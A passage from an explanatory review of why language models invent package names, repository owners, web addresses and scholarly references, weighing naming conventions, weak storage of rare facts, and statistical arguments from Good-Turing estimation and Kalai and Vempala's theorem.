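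Other patterns then determine what the model writes next. Many well-known projects have an account with the same name as the project, such as the web framework Django at `django/django` and the server software Kubernetes at `kubernetes/kubernetes`. The same pattern gives `librepods/librepods`, which was the most frequent answer from five of the six models, at 76 to 87%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 16% of the time. Once the model has written the owner, it only has to copy the rest of the address from the prompt, and the finished command looks correct.

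The old repositories matter as much to this view as the recent ones. None of them has the same name as its owner, so a model that always followed the convention would have been wrong every time. Four of the six models made no errors on these repositories. Their stored knowledge overrode the convention, as expected if models follow it only when recall fails.

In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never gave the right owner. It had probably never seen the name in training, so it was more like an adult who says "shended" because they have never heard "shent" than a child who briefly forgets "went". Partial recall is rarer in these data. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong owner for `You-Dont-Know-JS`, a famous series of programming books, in 19% of its answers. Four models sometimes gave the right owner for the recent `VoxCPM`, with error rates from 23 to 99%. They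 may have stored that owner weakly, or inferred it from `MiniCPM`, an older and better-known repository from the same group.

The old repositories have over 180,000 stars (user bookmarks) each, while most of the recent ones have fewer than 30,000, so the gap between 92.4% and 0.9% does not show that age itself makes the difference. Spira and colleagues think the main cause is whether the training text included the repository. Every repository that a model resolved correctly was older than that model's official training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Their explanation is plausible, but fame could have added to the effect, because training text mentions famous repositories more often. Testing old repositories that few people use would help to separate the two effects.

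The sample is also small. The 9,000 queries cover only fifteen repositories, with each query repeated 100 times, which shows how consistent a model is. All six models date from 2025. Newer models may have learned who owns these repositories, so repeating the test would require newer repositories.

The choice of repositories is a further difficulty for the view. None of the ten recent owners shares the repository's name either, so repeating the name would always be wrong. The same guess would be correct for a new project with an account under its own name. These figures therefore cannot show how often the convention helps a model compared with how often it misleads one.

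Repeated names account for fewer than half of the answers even in the GPT models. Depending on the model, 34 to 64% of the addresses named an account that exists but has no connection with the project. For one repository, Claude Opus 4.5 gave `anthropics`, its own developer's account, as the owner in all 100 answers. On average, a model produced 1.4 different addresses for each old repository and 29.7 for each recent one, whereas a single rule would have produced only one. Some of the other owner names consist of the repository's name and an ending such as "project" or "-io", which is also a regular way to name an account. The models therefore seem to draw on several competing patterns.

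A preference for famous names probably does not explain the owners that exist. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. In every setting, the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. The errors seemed to follow associations between a person and a particular attribute, such as an institution or field. An association between Anthropic and coding tools could similarly lead a model to the owner `anthropics`, though Spira and colleagues did not test this.

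The repeated names also have a simpler explanation. A model may just copy the repository's name from the prompt. Repetition is one of the behaviors models fall back on when they are uncertain, and *From Loops to Oops* (2024) shows models changing from one fallback to another within a single answer. Copying does not explain the owners with added endings, but it could explain many of the rest. Asking for the same names on a site where owners and projects rarely share a name would test this. A model that copies should still repeat the name there, while one that has learned GitHub's convention should do so less.

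The setting also affects how often a model repeats the name. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash's most frequent false answer for three of the ten recent repositories when the team queried the model directly, and for eight when they used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both cases, so a high rate of regular errors doesn't directly measure weak memory in models, just as it doesn't in children.

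### Which part of a web address models invent

Web addresses allow a finer comparison because some parts of an address are much more common than others. In `docs.example.com/guide/install`, the domain is `example.com`, `docs` is a subdomain that the domain's owner has set up, and `/guide/install` is the path to a single page. Every page's address includes the domain, so training text normally repeats it far more often than any one path. If models build names where recall is weak, they should mostly keep real domains and invent subdomains and paths.

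*Phantom Squatting* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a large collection of such addresses. The team had a program study the products and websites of 913 brands and write 685,339 prompts about them. Two small commercial models released in 2025 answered the prompts at three temperatures. They produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455, or about 37%, did not exist. Of these nonexistent addresses, 49.7% had an invented path on a real site, 39.5% an invented subdomain of a real domain, and 10.8% an invented domain.

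Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke fabrication, so these totals don't represent everyday rates. The program mentioned a brand's real services and exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise or complete a story with official-sounding details. An ordinary request for a company's home page does far less to provoke fabrication.

The breakdown broadly fits the view, since about nine in ten of the nonexistent addresses kept a real domain. However, the prompts concerned named brands, and a brand's domain is often just its name followed by `.com`, so a model could have built many of the real domains by convention too. The breakdown also varied between the two models. An invented path appeared in 56.6% of the nonexistent addresses from one model but only about 35% of those from the other, where 45.1% had an invented subdomain and 20.0% an invented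 domain.

Unit 42's figures do not entirely agree with one another either. It counts about 250,000 unregistered domains in the collection but classes only about 87,630 addresses as having an invented domain. Each address contains only one domain, so the two numbers cannot both be right as described. The breakdown is best read as a rough guide.

Invented addresses can follow regular patterns. When asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, one of the models gave an address beginning with `admin.`. For the billing portal it used `billing.`, and for a test version of the payment system it used `sandbox.` and ended the address with `/payment/api/v1/pay`. Many companies name their pages this way. In these examples, though, the model also invented the domain, so there was no real site whose names it could have failed to recall.

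### What the view predicts

If the view is right, fabricated names should follow naming conventions more closely than the real names they replace, and separately trained models should often invent the same ones. Errors should also be most common where real names break those conventions.

The owner names that models gave for repositories fit the prediction about regularity. Depending on the model, between 10 and 47% of answers repeated the repository's name as the owner's, while none of the real owners shared their repository's name. But fifteen popular repositories are a poor guide to GitHub as a whole, where many projects share their owner's name. A fair test would compare the false names with a random sample of real ones.

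Different models sometimes give the same answer. For two of the ten recent repositories, all six models at least sometimes used the repository's name as the owner's name, in about 200 of 600 answers for each repository. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models in that study invented. Shared conventions would explain this, but so would shared training text that contains the same mistakes. The overlap in repository owners is also limited. Only 18 of the 1,616 different false addresses had an unregistered owner and came from more than one model.

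The prediction about exceptions would be the most informative to test, but it has the least evidence. Researchers would need regular and irregular names that appear equally often in training text. Otherwise, a high error rate on irregular names could be due to their rarity. Spira and colleagues could not make this comparison because all the repositories in their study break the convention.

Churilov's comparison of programming languages is more relevant. All five models fabricated a larger share of Python packages than of JavaScript packages, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's fairly uniform style better than Python's mixture of single words, underscores, dots and hyphens. But in 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found the higher rate in JavaScript. The two registries' naming styles did not reverse in two years, so style alone cannot explain both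 results. A mixture of styles also differs from a strong rule with exceptions, because it gives a model several patterns, none of which is clearly the rule.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes a related "name regularity bias" in models asked to identify people's names in a text. It argues that models rely on typical patterns and can therefore go wrong on unusual names. In one example, GPT-4o mistook a real surname for a nonexistent substance. This is some indirect support for the prediction, but classifying a name in a text is a different task from recalling one.

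### Where the comparison with "goed" breaks down

A child who says "goed" should have said "went", and some fabricated names also have a correct form that the model should have produced. Willison (2024) describes how Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models, which repeatedly generated instructions to install `huggingface-cli`. The intended command-line tool is part of the `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado has since registered the false name with a harmless package. Repository owners are similar, because each repository has one real owner, and recalling that owner would prevent the error.

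Many fabricated names have no real counterpart that the model could have recalled instead. A model may invent a package for a task that no package performs, or an article on a question that nobody has studied. Blocking, as Aronoff described it, requires a stored form with the same meaning, and in these cases none exists. Even a model that remembered every real package would have to recognize that none fits, which is a different ability from retrieving one. The view can explain the form of the invented name, but it leaves open why the model gives a name at all.

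Tests where the user supplies the false name illustrate the difference. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to satisfy, and gave them to 17 models with public weights. Some requests contained a misspelled version of a real package name. The models avoided that trap 86% of the time, for example by using the real package instead. When requests called for a plausible npm package that has never existed, the models wrote the code 94% of the time, and some added install instructions and described the package's options.

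A misspelled name is close to a stored one, which can replace it much as "went" replaces "goed", but a plausible new name has no close stored name to replace it. This reading fits the results, but the models did not coin the names themselves, so the test shows only that they readily accept a possible name as an actual one. The tendency to accept false names may also be partly separate from the tendency to produce them. The models Dasu and colleagues tested accepted nonexistent Python packages only 63% of the time, well below the rate for npm, whereas the models Churilov tested fabricated more names in Python. This contrast is tentative because the two studies used different models and prompts, and the npm figure rests on only twelve requests.

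Larger models did only slightly better on these package requests. The four smallest models accepted every nonexistent npm and Rust package, and the five largest still accepted 85%. The improvement was greater on theoretical impossibilities, such as an algorithm that would contradict a proven theorem, where the rate of false answers fell from 84% to 32%. Greater capacity may let a model store more real names, but the model still has no direct record that a given name doesn't exist. The failure is not inevitable, since one large model, MiniMax-M3, accepted only half of the nonexistent packages.

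Naming conventions also have far more exceptions than the *-ed* rule. A GitHub account can share its name with at most one of its repositories, so every other repository it owns is an exception to the convention. The exceptions almost certainly exceed the limit set by Yang's tolerance principle, so under that principle the convention should not be productive, but the models often followed it.

Frequency may explain why, since it also influenced GPT-J's choice of noun endings. A few famous projects, such as Django and Kubernetes, appear very often in training text, and their addresses could lead a model to favor the pattern even if most repositories do not follow it. The false addresses would then be closer to imitations of these famous names than to products of a general rule.

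## The view that rare facts are too weakly stored

On this view, models make up names because they can't recall real ones that rarely appeared in the training text. Training strengthens a fact a little each time it appears, so a fact that appears only a few times stays too weak to recall. Most packages, papers and web pages appear this rarely.

### How frequency affects recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often facts appear in the training text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

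People who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the model already mostly got wrong. This is causal evidence that a model needs the documents, although it doesn't show how much each additional document helps.

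Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as an easier measure of how often people write about something. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, a model with six billion parameters answered 15% correctly, and the far larger GPT-3 answered 19% correctly. They concluded that increasing model size helps mainly with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues did find steady gains on rare facts as models grew, but estimated that high accuracy would take at least a quadrillion parameters.

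More recent evidence also shows steady gains. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning. Li argues that better training can pack reasoning skills into fewer parameters, while a fact that nobody could derive, such as the year a contest began, always takes up space. Many identifiers are also facts that nobody could derive.

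Li also followed one set of names over time. In May 2024, GPT-4o could describe Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge names from the 2023 contest.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and a birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people so they could control how often each fact appeared. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 when each appeared 100 times.

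Irrelevant training text reduces a model's capacity for rare facts much more than for common ones. When the training text contained seven times as much useless material as useful material, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts with 1,000 exposures. Real training text is full of material unrelated to any given package or paper, so this condition is probably closer to a rare identifier's situation.

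The figure of 2 bits per parameter isn't universal. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter with random strings, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 with random labels. All three experiments used artificial data, which lets researchers calculate exactly how much there is to learn.

Even the lower estimates of capacity suggest that lack of space is not the main obstacle to storing names. Suppose a registry holds five million package names and each takes 50 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the whole list would fit into 125 million parameters, less than 2% of a model with seven billion. A model has much else to store, but the more serious obstacle is that most of these names appear only a few times in its training data.

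### A formula for recalling references

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula and tested it on scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, testing a few of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The prompt allowed only a list, with no commentary.

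The models returned 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify looked for each one in several indexes and compared its title, identifier, authors, year and place of publication with the closest match. Matching details raised the reference's authenticity score and contradictory ones lowered it. The team multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the reference was to the topic, and called the result quality, which runs from 0 to 1. A real paper with a wrong year loses points, so quality is not the share of references that exist.

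They fitted the formula to 3,661 references from the 16 models that have a known size and use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P must be in billions, since a plain count would give a quality of almost exactly 1 for every model. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 100,000 works, the sum is 1.337 + 2.300 − 5.190 = −1.553, which gives a quality of about 0.17. The formula gives these values for other cases:

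| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 100,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The two coefficients imply that a model needs to be about twice as large to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth as many works.

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, with size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic for 18. Much of the rest comes from differences in how developers train their models. The formula makes identical predictions for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but their average scores were 0.32 and 0.05. The fit is better within single model families, at 74 to 94%, but two of the four families had only three models each, and a line can easily pass close to three points.

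### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by how networks seem to store facts. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and each one overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers call this superposition. When the network retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of every concept that overlaps with it.

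Two directions chosen at random in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less interference between concepts. A concept that appears often in the training text has a stronger signal. The model recalls a concept if its signal exceeds the interference.

If signal strength and interference both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, which is the expression inside the formula. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues chose σ for convenience and say that their data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others. They did not examine the models' internal workings, so the formula could be accurate even if the explanation is wrong.

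The "noise" in this account comes from other stored concepts and does not change from one request to the next. It can therefore explain the finding by Spracklen and colleagues that some prompts produce the same false package name every time.

### From templates to real references

The curve has three parts, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. On the floor, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave 215 references, and the service could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to one real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared for all 24 topics.

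On the ramp, quality rises steadily with model size and frequency, and many answers are partly right. The service fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B model and 72% from the 405B model. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. Most of the remaining references had some details right and others wrong.

Gains are small near the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85. But a high average can hide weak recall of narrow topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school dropout topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both numbers are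 far outside the range of model sizes they used to fit the formula.

### What the number of works measures

Nobody outside the companies can count how often a paper appears in the training text of most of these models, so Smith and colleagues used the number of works on its topic (S) as a proxy. This number also changes how hard the task is. A model asked to name ten works on education can choose the ten most famous out of millions. A model asked for ten on preventing school dropout in rural areas may have only 32 to choose from, possibly none of them famous. A well-read person would also find the second request harder. Some of the effect of S may therefore reflect the supply of famous works.

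A second analysis avoids this problem by using citation counts. If frequency controls recall, small models should recall only the most famous papers, and larger models should also recall less famous ones. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the correlation between size and median citations was −0.79. This is the better evidence for the view, although it leaves out the smallest models, which gave too few correct references.

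Other studies have found a similar preference for famous work. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment by Algaba and colleagues, who removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked three models to suggest them. The real papers the models suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers actually cited. Naser reports that Mugaanyi and colleagues found fabrication rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries, which probably have less text written about them.

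Smith and colleagues also note that their evidence is correlational. Larger models often have better training data, and the team could not vary model size and data quality separately. The experiments that do establish cause, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li, tested quiz answers and invented biographies. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on references or package names, for example by adding invented packages to the training text at different frequencies.

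Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so the other four authors checked its verdicts against human judgments of 288 references. The two agreed 94.4% of the time. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so it never passed a fabrication as real in this sample. If it missed obscure papers more often than famous ones, it would exaggerate the effect of rarity. But all 17 references contained an error, which could by itself explain why the service missed them. The team has published the data on the open models, so others can check this.

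### Citation counts and accuracy

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Junichiro Niimi studied the same question by asking GPT-4.1 to suggest five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Niimi checked all 100 by hand on Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some false details, and 17 did not exist.

Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate details. The similarity between the model's version and the real record had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Above roughly 1,000 citations, many records were almost perfect, and Niimi concludes that the model has memorized such papers nearly word for word. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, a longer study of the same 100 records, puts the transition to memorization between about 90 and 1,248 citations.

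The upper threshold of 1,248 citations is less firm than it looks. Niimi chose it by looking at where the points cluster near the top of the graph and taking the lowest citation count in that cluster. GPT-4.1 still got several papers with far more citations wrong. For example, it gave the wrong title for one of Ian Goodfellow's papers on generative adversarial networks, which has 19,612 citations. Goodfellow has another famous paper with nearly the same title, and Niimi suggests that the model merged the two titles with that of a survey. A strong signal may therefore not be enough when a similar one is equally strong.

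The correlation also does little to explain why some references don't exist at all, because an invented paper has no citation count. Niimi still included all 100 records when comparing the more cited half with the less cited half. If the 17 invented papers were counted as having no citations, they automatically fell into the less cited half and lowered its average score. A better test would start from real papers with known citation counts and ask the model for the details of each.

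In the longer study, titles and first authors become accurate at fairly low citation counts, while coauthors and journal names start to improve only at around 1,000 citations. This makes sense if frequency matters, because people often mention a paper by its title and first author without listing the rest. A model can therefore learn one part of a reference well and another poorly.

The year of publication was the exception, as its accuracy was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a plausible year from the topic. A simpler explanation is that the prompt influenced the year, since it asked for recent papers and included a format example dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi shows beside the real records, the model gave 2023 for a paper from an earlier year.

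The prompt also required five papers in a fixed format and forbade any explanation. Niimi says this effectively prevented the model from answering that it did not know. The model could leave a field blank if unsure, but the prompt did not allow it to list fewer than five papers. The 17% rate may therefore be higher than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, asked small open models about the contents of 293 prize-winning papers on language technology. The papers behind false answers had about as many citations as those behind correct ones. This is weak evidence against the view, because prize-winning papers are all fairly well known and the prompts supplied the title and authors. It does suggest that a model may not have stored what a paper says even when the paper is well known.

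### Stored but hard to recall

The most serious challenge to this view is evidence that large models have stored most rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer and having it continue. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions without the passage.

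GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered directly. Popularity made much more difference to recall than to storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of the stored facts from the least viewed. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

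Smaller models lack many of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with one billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. The view that rare facts are poorly stored therefore describes small models better than the largest ones.

These results are still compatible with the view if storage is a matter of degree. A passage of about a hundred words gives the model many more cues than a short question, so it may bring out a fact that is too weakly stored to recall otherwise. Calderon and colleagues didn't measure how strongly each fact was stored, so they can't rule this out. Wikipedia facts are also fairly prominent. The subject of an article is usually mentioned elsewhere on the web, whereas a minor package may appear in only a handful of documents.

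Models also recalled facts less often when a question gave the second of two names in the source text and asked for the first. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when it reversed it. The GitHub test by Spira and colleagues used the reversed order, because it gave models a repository's name and asked for the owner, which comes first in the address. This could explain some of the errors but not most of them, since the same models made almost no mistakes on famous old repositories.

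What could prevent a fabricated name depends on whether the model has stored the real one. If it hasn't, only more training or an outside source can supply the name. If the name is stored but hard to retrieve, a better question or more time to reason might be enough. Similarly, children who say "goed" after using "went" correctly for months know the right word but fail to retrieve it.

### What weak storage leaves open

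Weak storage explains why a model gets a name wrong, but it could equally lead to a blank, a garbled string or a different real name. It can partly explain the form of these errors. Almost every reference has authors, a year, a title and a journal, so training strengthens this format far more than it strengthens any single reference. The same is true of common surnames. A model that has lost the details of a paper can therefore still recall what a reference looks like, as Qwen3 8B did when it used "Smith" for every topic.

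Other errors follow patterns that frequency alone doesn't predict. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 misdated two papers to 2023 and gave both papers volume numbers from that year. It put Goodfellow's 2020 paper in volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM* instead of volume 63, and the other paper in volume 36 of a conference series whose 2020 volume is number 33. Both series publish one volume a year, so the volume numbers are three too high, just as the 2023 date is three years after 2020. This suggests that the model had learned how volumes and years go together.

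Similarly, weak storage explains why a model cannot recall the owner of `librepods`, but not why it so often repeats the repository's name instead. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) suggest that models assemble false references from names, title words and venues that are common in a field. They found that 13 models fabricated references at rates from 14% to 95%, but they did not test whether the models assemble them this way.

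Whether a model answers at all depends on what its training rewards as well as on how strongly it has stored the fact. For one nonexistent paper in Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 left out the volume and page numbers, as the prompt allowed when it was unsure, but still supplied four authors, a title and a journal.

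## The view that some fabrication is statistically unavoidable

In the first two explanations, the model either never stored the real name firmly or could not retrieve it. On a third view, a model would fabricate some names even if it remembered everything in its training text. No body of text mentions every fact, so a model that predicts text well must assign some probability to names missing from its training text. Most of these possible names are not real, and the model can't distinguish the ones that are. Two computer scientists, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, turned this argument into a theorem, using a formula from wartime codebreaking.

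### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone collects ten install commands. Four install `numpy`, three install `requests`, and `flask`, `scipy` and `pillow` appear once each. The next command could install a package not yet in the collection, because programmers use other packages too. Dividing each count by ten wrongly puts the chance of this at zero, since it gives `numpy` 40%, `requests` 30% and the others 10% each, which already adds up to 100%.

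Alan Turing found a better estimate, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good published it with credit to him. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagined someone sampling animals and asked how likely the next one was to belong to a new species. The answer is approximately

n₁ / N

where N is the size of the sample and n₁ is the number of singletons, the species that occur exactly once. For the ten commands it is 3/10, or 30%.

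This works because a command's package is missing from the other nine commands only if it is a singleton. Three of the ten commands therefore name a package that is new relative to the rest, and the eleventh should have about the same chance of naming a new one. The formula divides by the number of mentions, not the number of different names, so the estimate is 30% even though three of the five packages are singletons. It gives the total probability of all unseen packages but does not identify any of them.

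Ten commands are far too few for a reliable estimate. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, give a realistic example from speech research. In a sample of 30,902 sound sequences, 120 occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next sequence is new is 120/30,902, or 0.0039. About 39 of the next 10,000 sequences should therefore be new. The formula assumes that each item is an independent draw with a fixed probability. Gale and Sampson warn that this assumption is usually false for language, but that the error is often harmless.

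### The same formula for suffixes

Baayen's measure of the productivity of a word-formation pattern has the same form. It divides the number of words with a given suffix that occur once in a sample by the total occurrences of all words with that suffix. Baayen (1993), in *Statistical Models for Word Frequency Distributions*, gives a value of 0.253 for the Dutch suffix *-je*, which forms diminutives such as *huisje*, "small house". About a quarter of further uses of *-je* should therefore be words that the sample lacks. For *-ing*, which forms nouns from verbs, the value is 0.038.

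The measure can reverse the ranking given by a simple count of words. Baayen's *Corpus linguistics in morphology* describes a larger Dutch corpus in which the verb prefix *ver-* occurs in 985 words and the suffix *-ster*, for female agents, in 370. But *ver-* scores 0.001 and *-ster* 0.031, because common verbs account for most uses of *ver-*. In an experiment, people given five minutes to list words with each affix invented many more with *-ster*. Baayen cautions that a singleton may not be a new word, since some have been in the language for centuries.

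Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018), in *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, tested singleton counts on 133 prefixes and suffixes in 1.24 billion words of Wikipedia. Singleton counts from samples of about three million words predicted well which affixes would have the most very rare words in the full text. But the assumption of fixed probabilities failed because technical terms such as "interaural" recur many times within a single specialized article.

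Package names probably cluster in the same way. If every obscure package appeared twice, both times on its own page, a count of mentions would include no singletons (names that appear only once), even though each new page would introduce a new name. Counting pages instead of mentions would fix this example, but not cases where several related pages repeat the same name.

Both formulas estimate how much unseen material to expect in further text from the same source. New items in that text, such as a Dutch diminutive or the name of a package a programmer has just installed, are normally real. When a speaker or model has to invent the item, however, a new diminutive is usually still acceptable, but a new package name is usually missing from the registry.

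The shared formula suggests how this view could combine with the view that models build names by rule. A large share of singletons would lead a model to assign more probability to new names, and conventions would shape the names it produces. This combination is only a conjecture, and the formula does not show that people and models form names by the same process.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

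In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first posted in 2023, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider a model under ideal conditions. Its training text is entirely true, each document contains at most one fact, and the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source. The model writes without a prompt.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, where the training text provides no evidence that any one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. False statements must also vastly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.

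The other condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. This does not require skill, because a forecaster who gives the annual average every day is also calibrated. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to models that generate statements. They group all the statements to which a model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the average frequency of the statements in each group in real text equals that probability.

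A model might give each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.0001, for a total of 10%. It is calibrated on this group if one of them appears in real text 10% of the time. That could be true even if only one of the statements ever appeared in real text and the other 999 were false. The model would then produce one of the false ones 9.99% of the time.

With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, the theorem guarantees that

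fabrication rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, the singleton share is the number of facts that occur once divided by n, and miscalibration measures the total mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof starts from the Good-Turing estimate that the facts missing from the training text have a total probability close to the singleton share. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about the same total probability. Almost all of those statements are false, and the model can't tell which are true, so almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model trains on a million documents, 200,000 of which contain a singleton, and there are ten million false statements for every true one. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.00003 and 0.007, so at least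 19.3% of the model's statements will be false.

No general lower bound on the fabrication rate of calibrated models can be much higher than the singleton share. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that divides a probability equal to the singleton share evenly among unseen statements and the rest evenly among seen ones. With enough training text, the program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate never exceeds the singleton share.

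The theorem doesn't depend on how a model works internally. Kalai and Vempala also argue that there is no purely statistical reason for writing one token at a time to cause fabrication, because next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over whole documents. A model may still choose words that leave it no accurate way to continue, as Spracklen suggests, but the reason would have to be something else, such as limited computation.

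### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover facts that follow a rule. For example, a model can infer that 572 < 120,523 even if that inequality was not in its training data. Names that follow a convention are an intermediate case, since a model can partly predict them.

Kalai and Vempala also exclude facts that usually occur more than once, such as references. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for models to invent references, and they suggest that limited model capacity may be a cause. The results of Smith and colleagues support this exclusion, because smaller models failed on many papers that training text had probably mentioned hundreds of times, and the singleton bound can't explain those failures, though weak storage can.

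It is harder to estimate what share of package names appear only once in training text. Most probably appear on a registry page, in a code repository and in some documentation. But model developers remove duplicate pages, and in very uneven distributions the share of items that occur once can stay constant however large the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala did not measure this share for any real kind of fact, and their figure of one half for lunch posts is an assumption.

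The theorem's bound also weakens as a model becomes less calibrated. If a model has a singleton share of 0.2 and a miscalibration of 0.3, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Most measurements of fabricated names come from chatbots and coding assistants that have been through such later training, so the theorem may not constrain these models.

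The 2024 theorem also does not account for a model that declines to answer. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

### Judging whether a string is valid

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the earlier analysis to include prompts and abstention, and derived the earlier bound from a more general result. They compared generating a valid string with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given string is valid. For package names, the judging task is to recognize whether a name is in the registry.

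The judging test draws half of its examples from the valid training text and half at random from the plausible errors. Any language model can take the test. If there are E possible errors, one counts a string as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid strings and δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces strings above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

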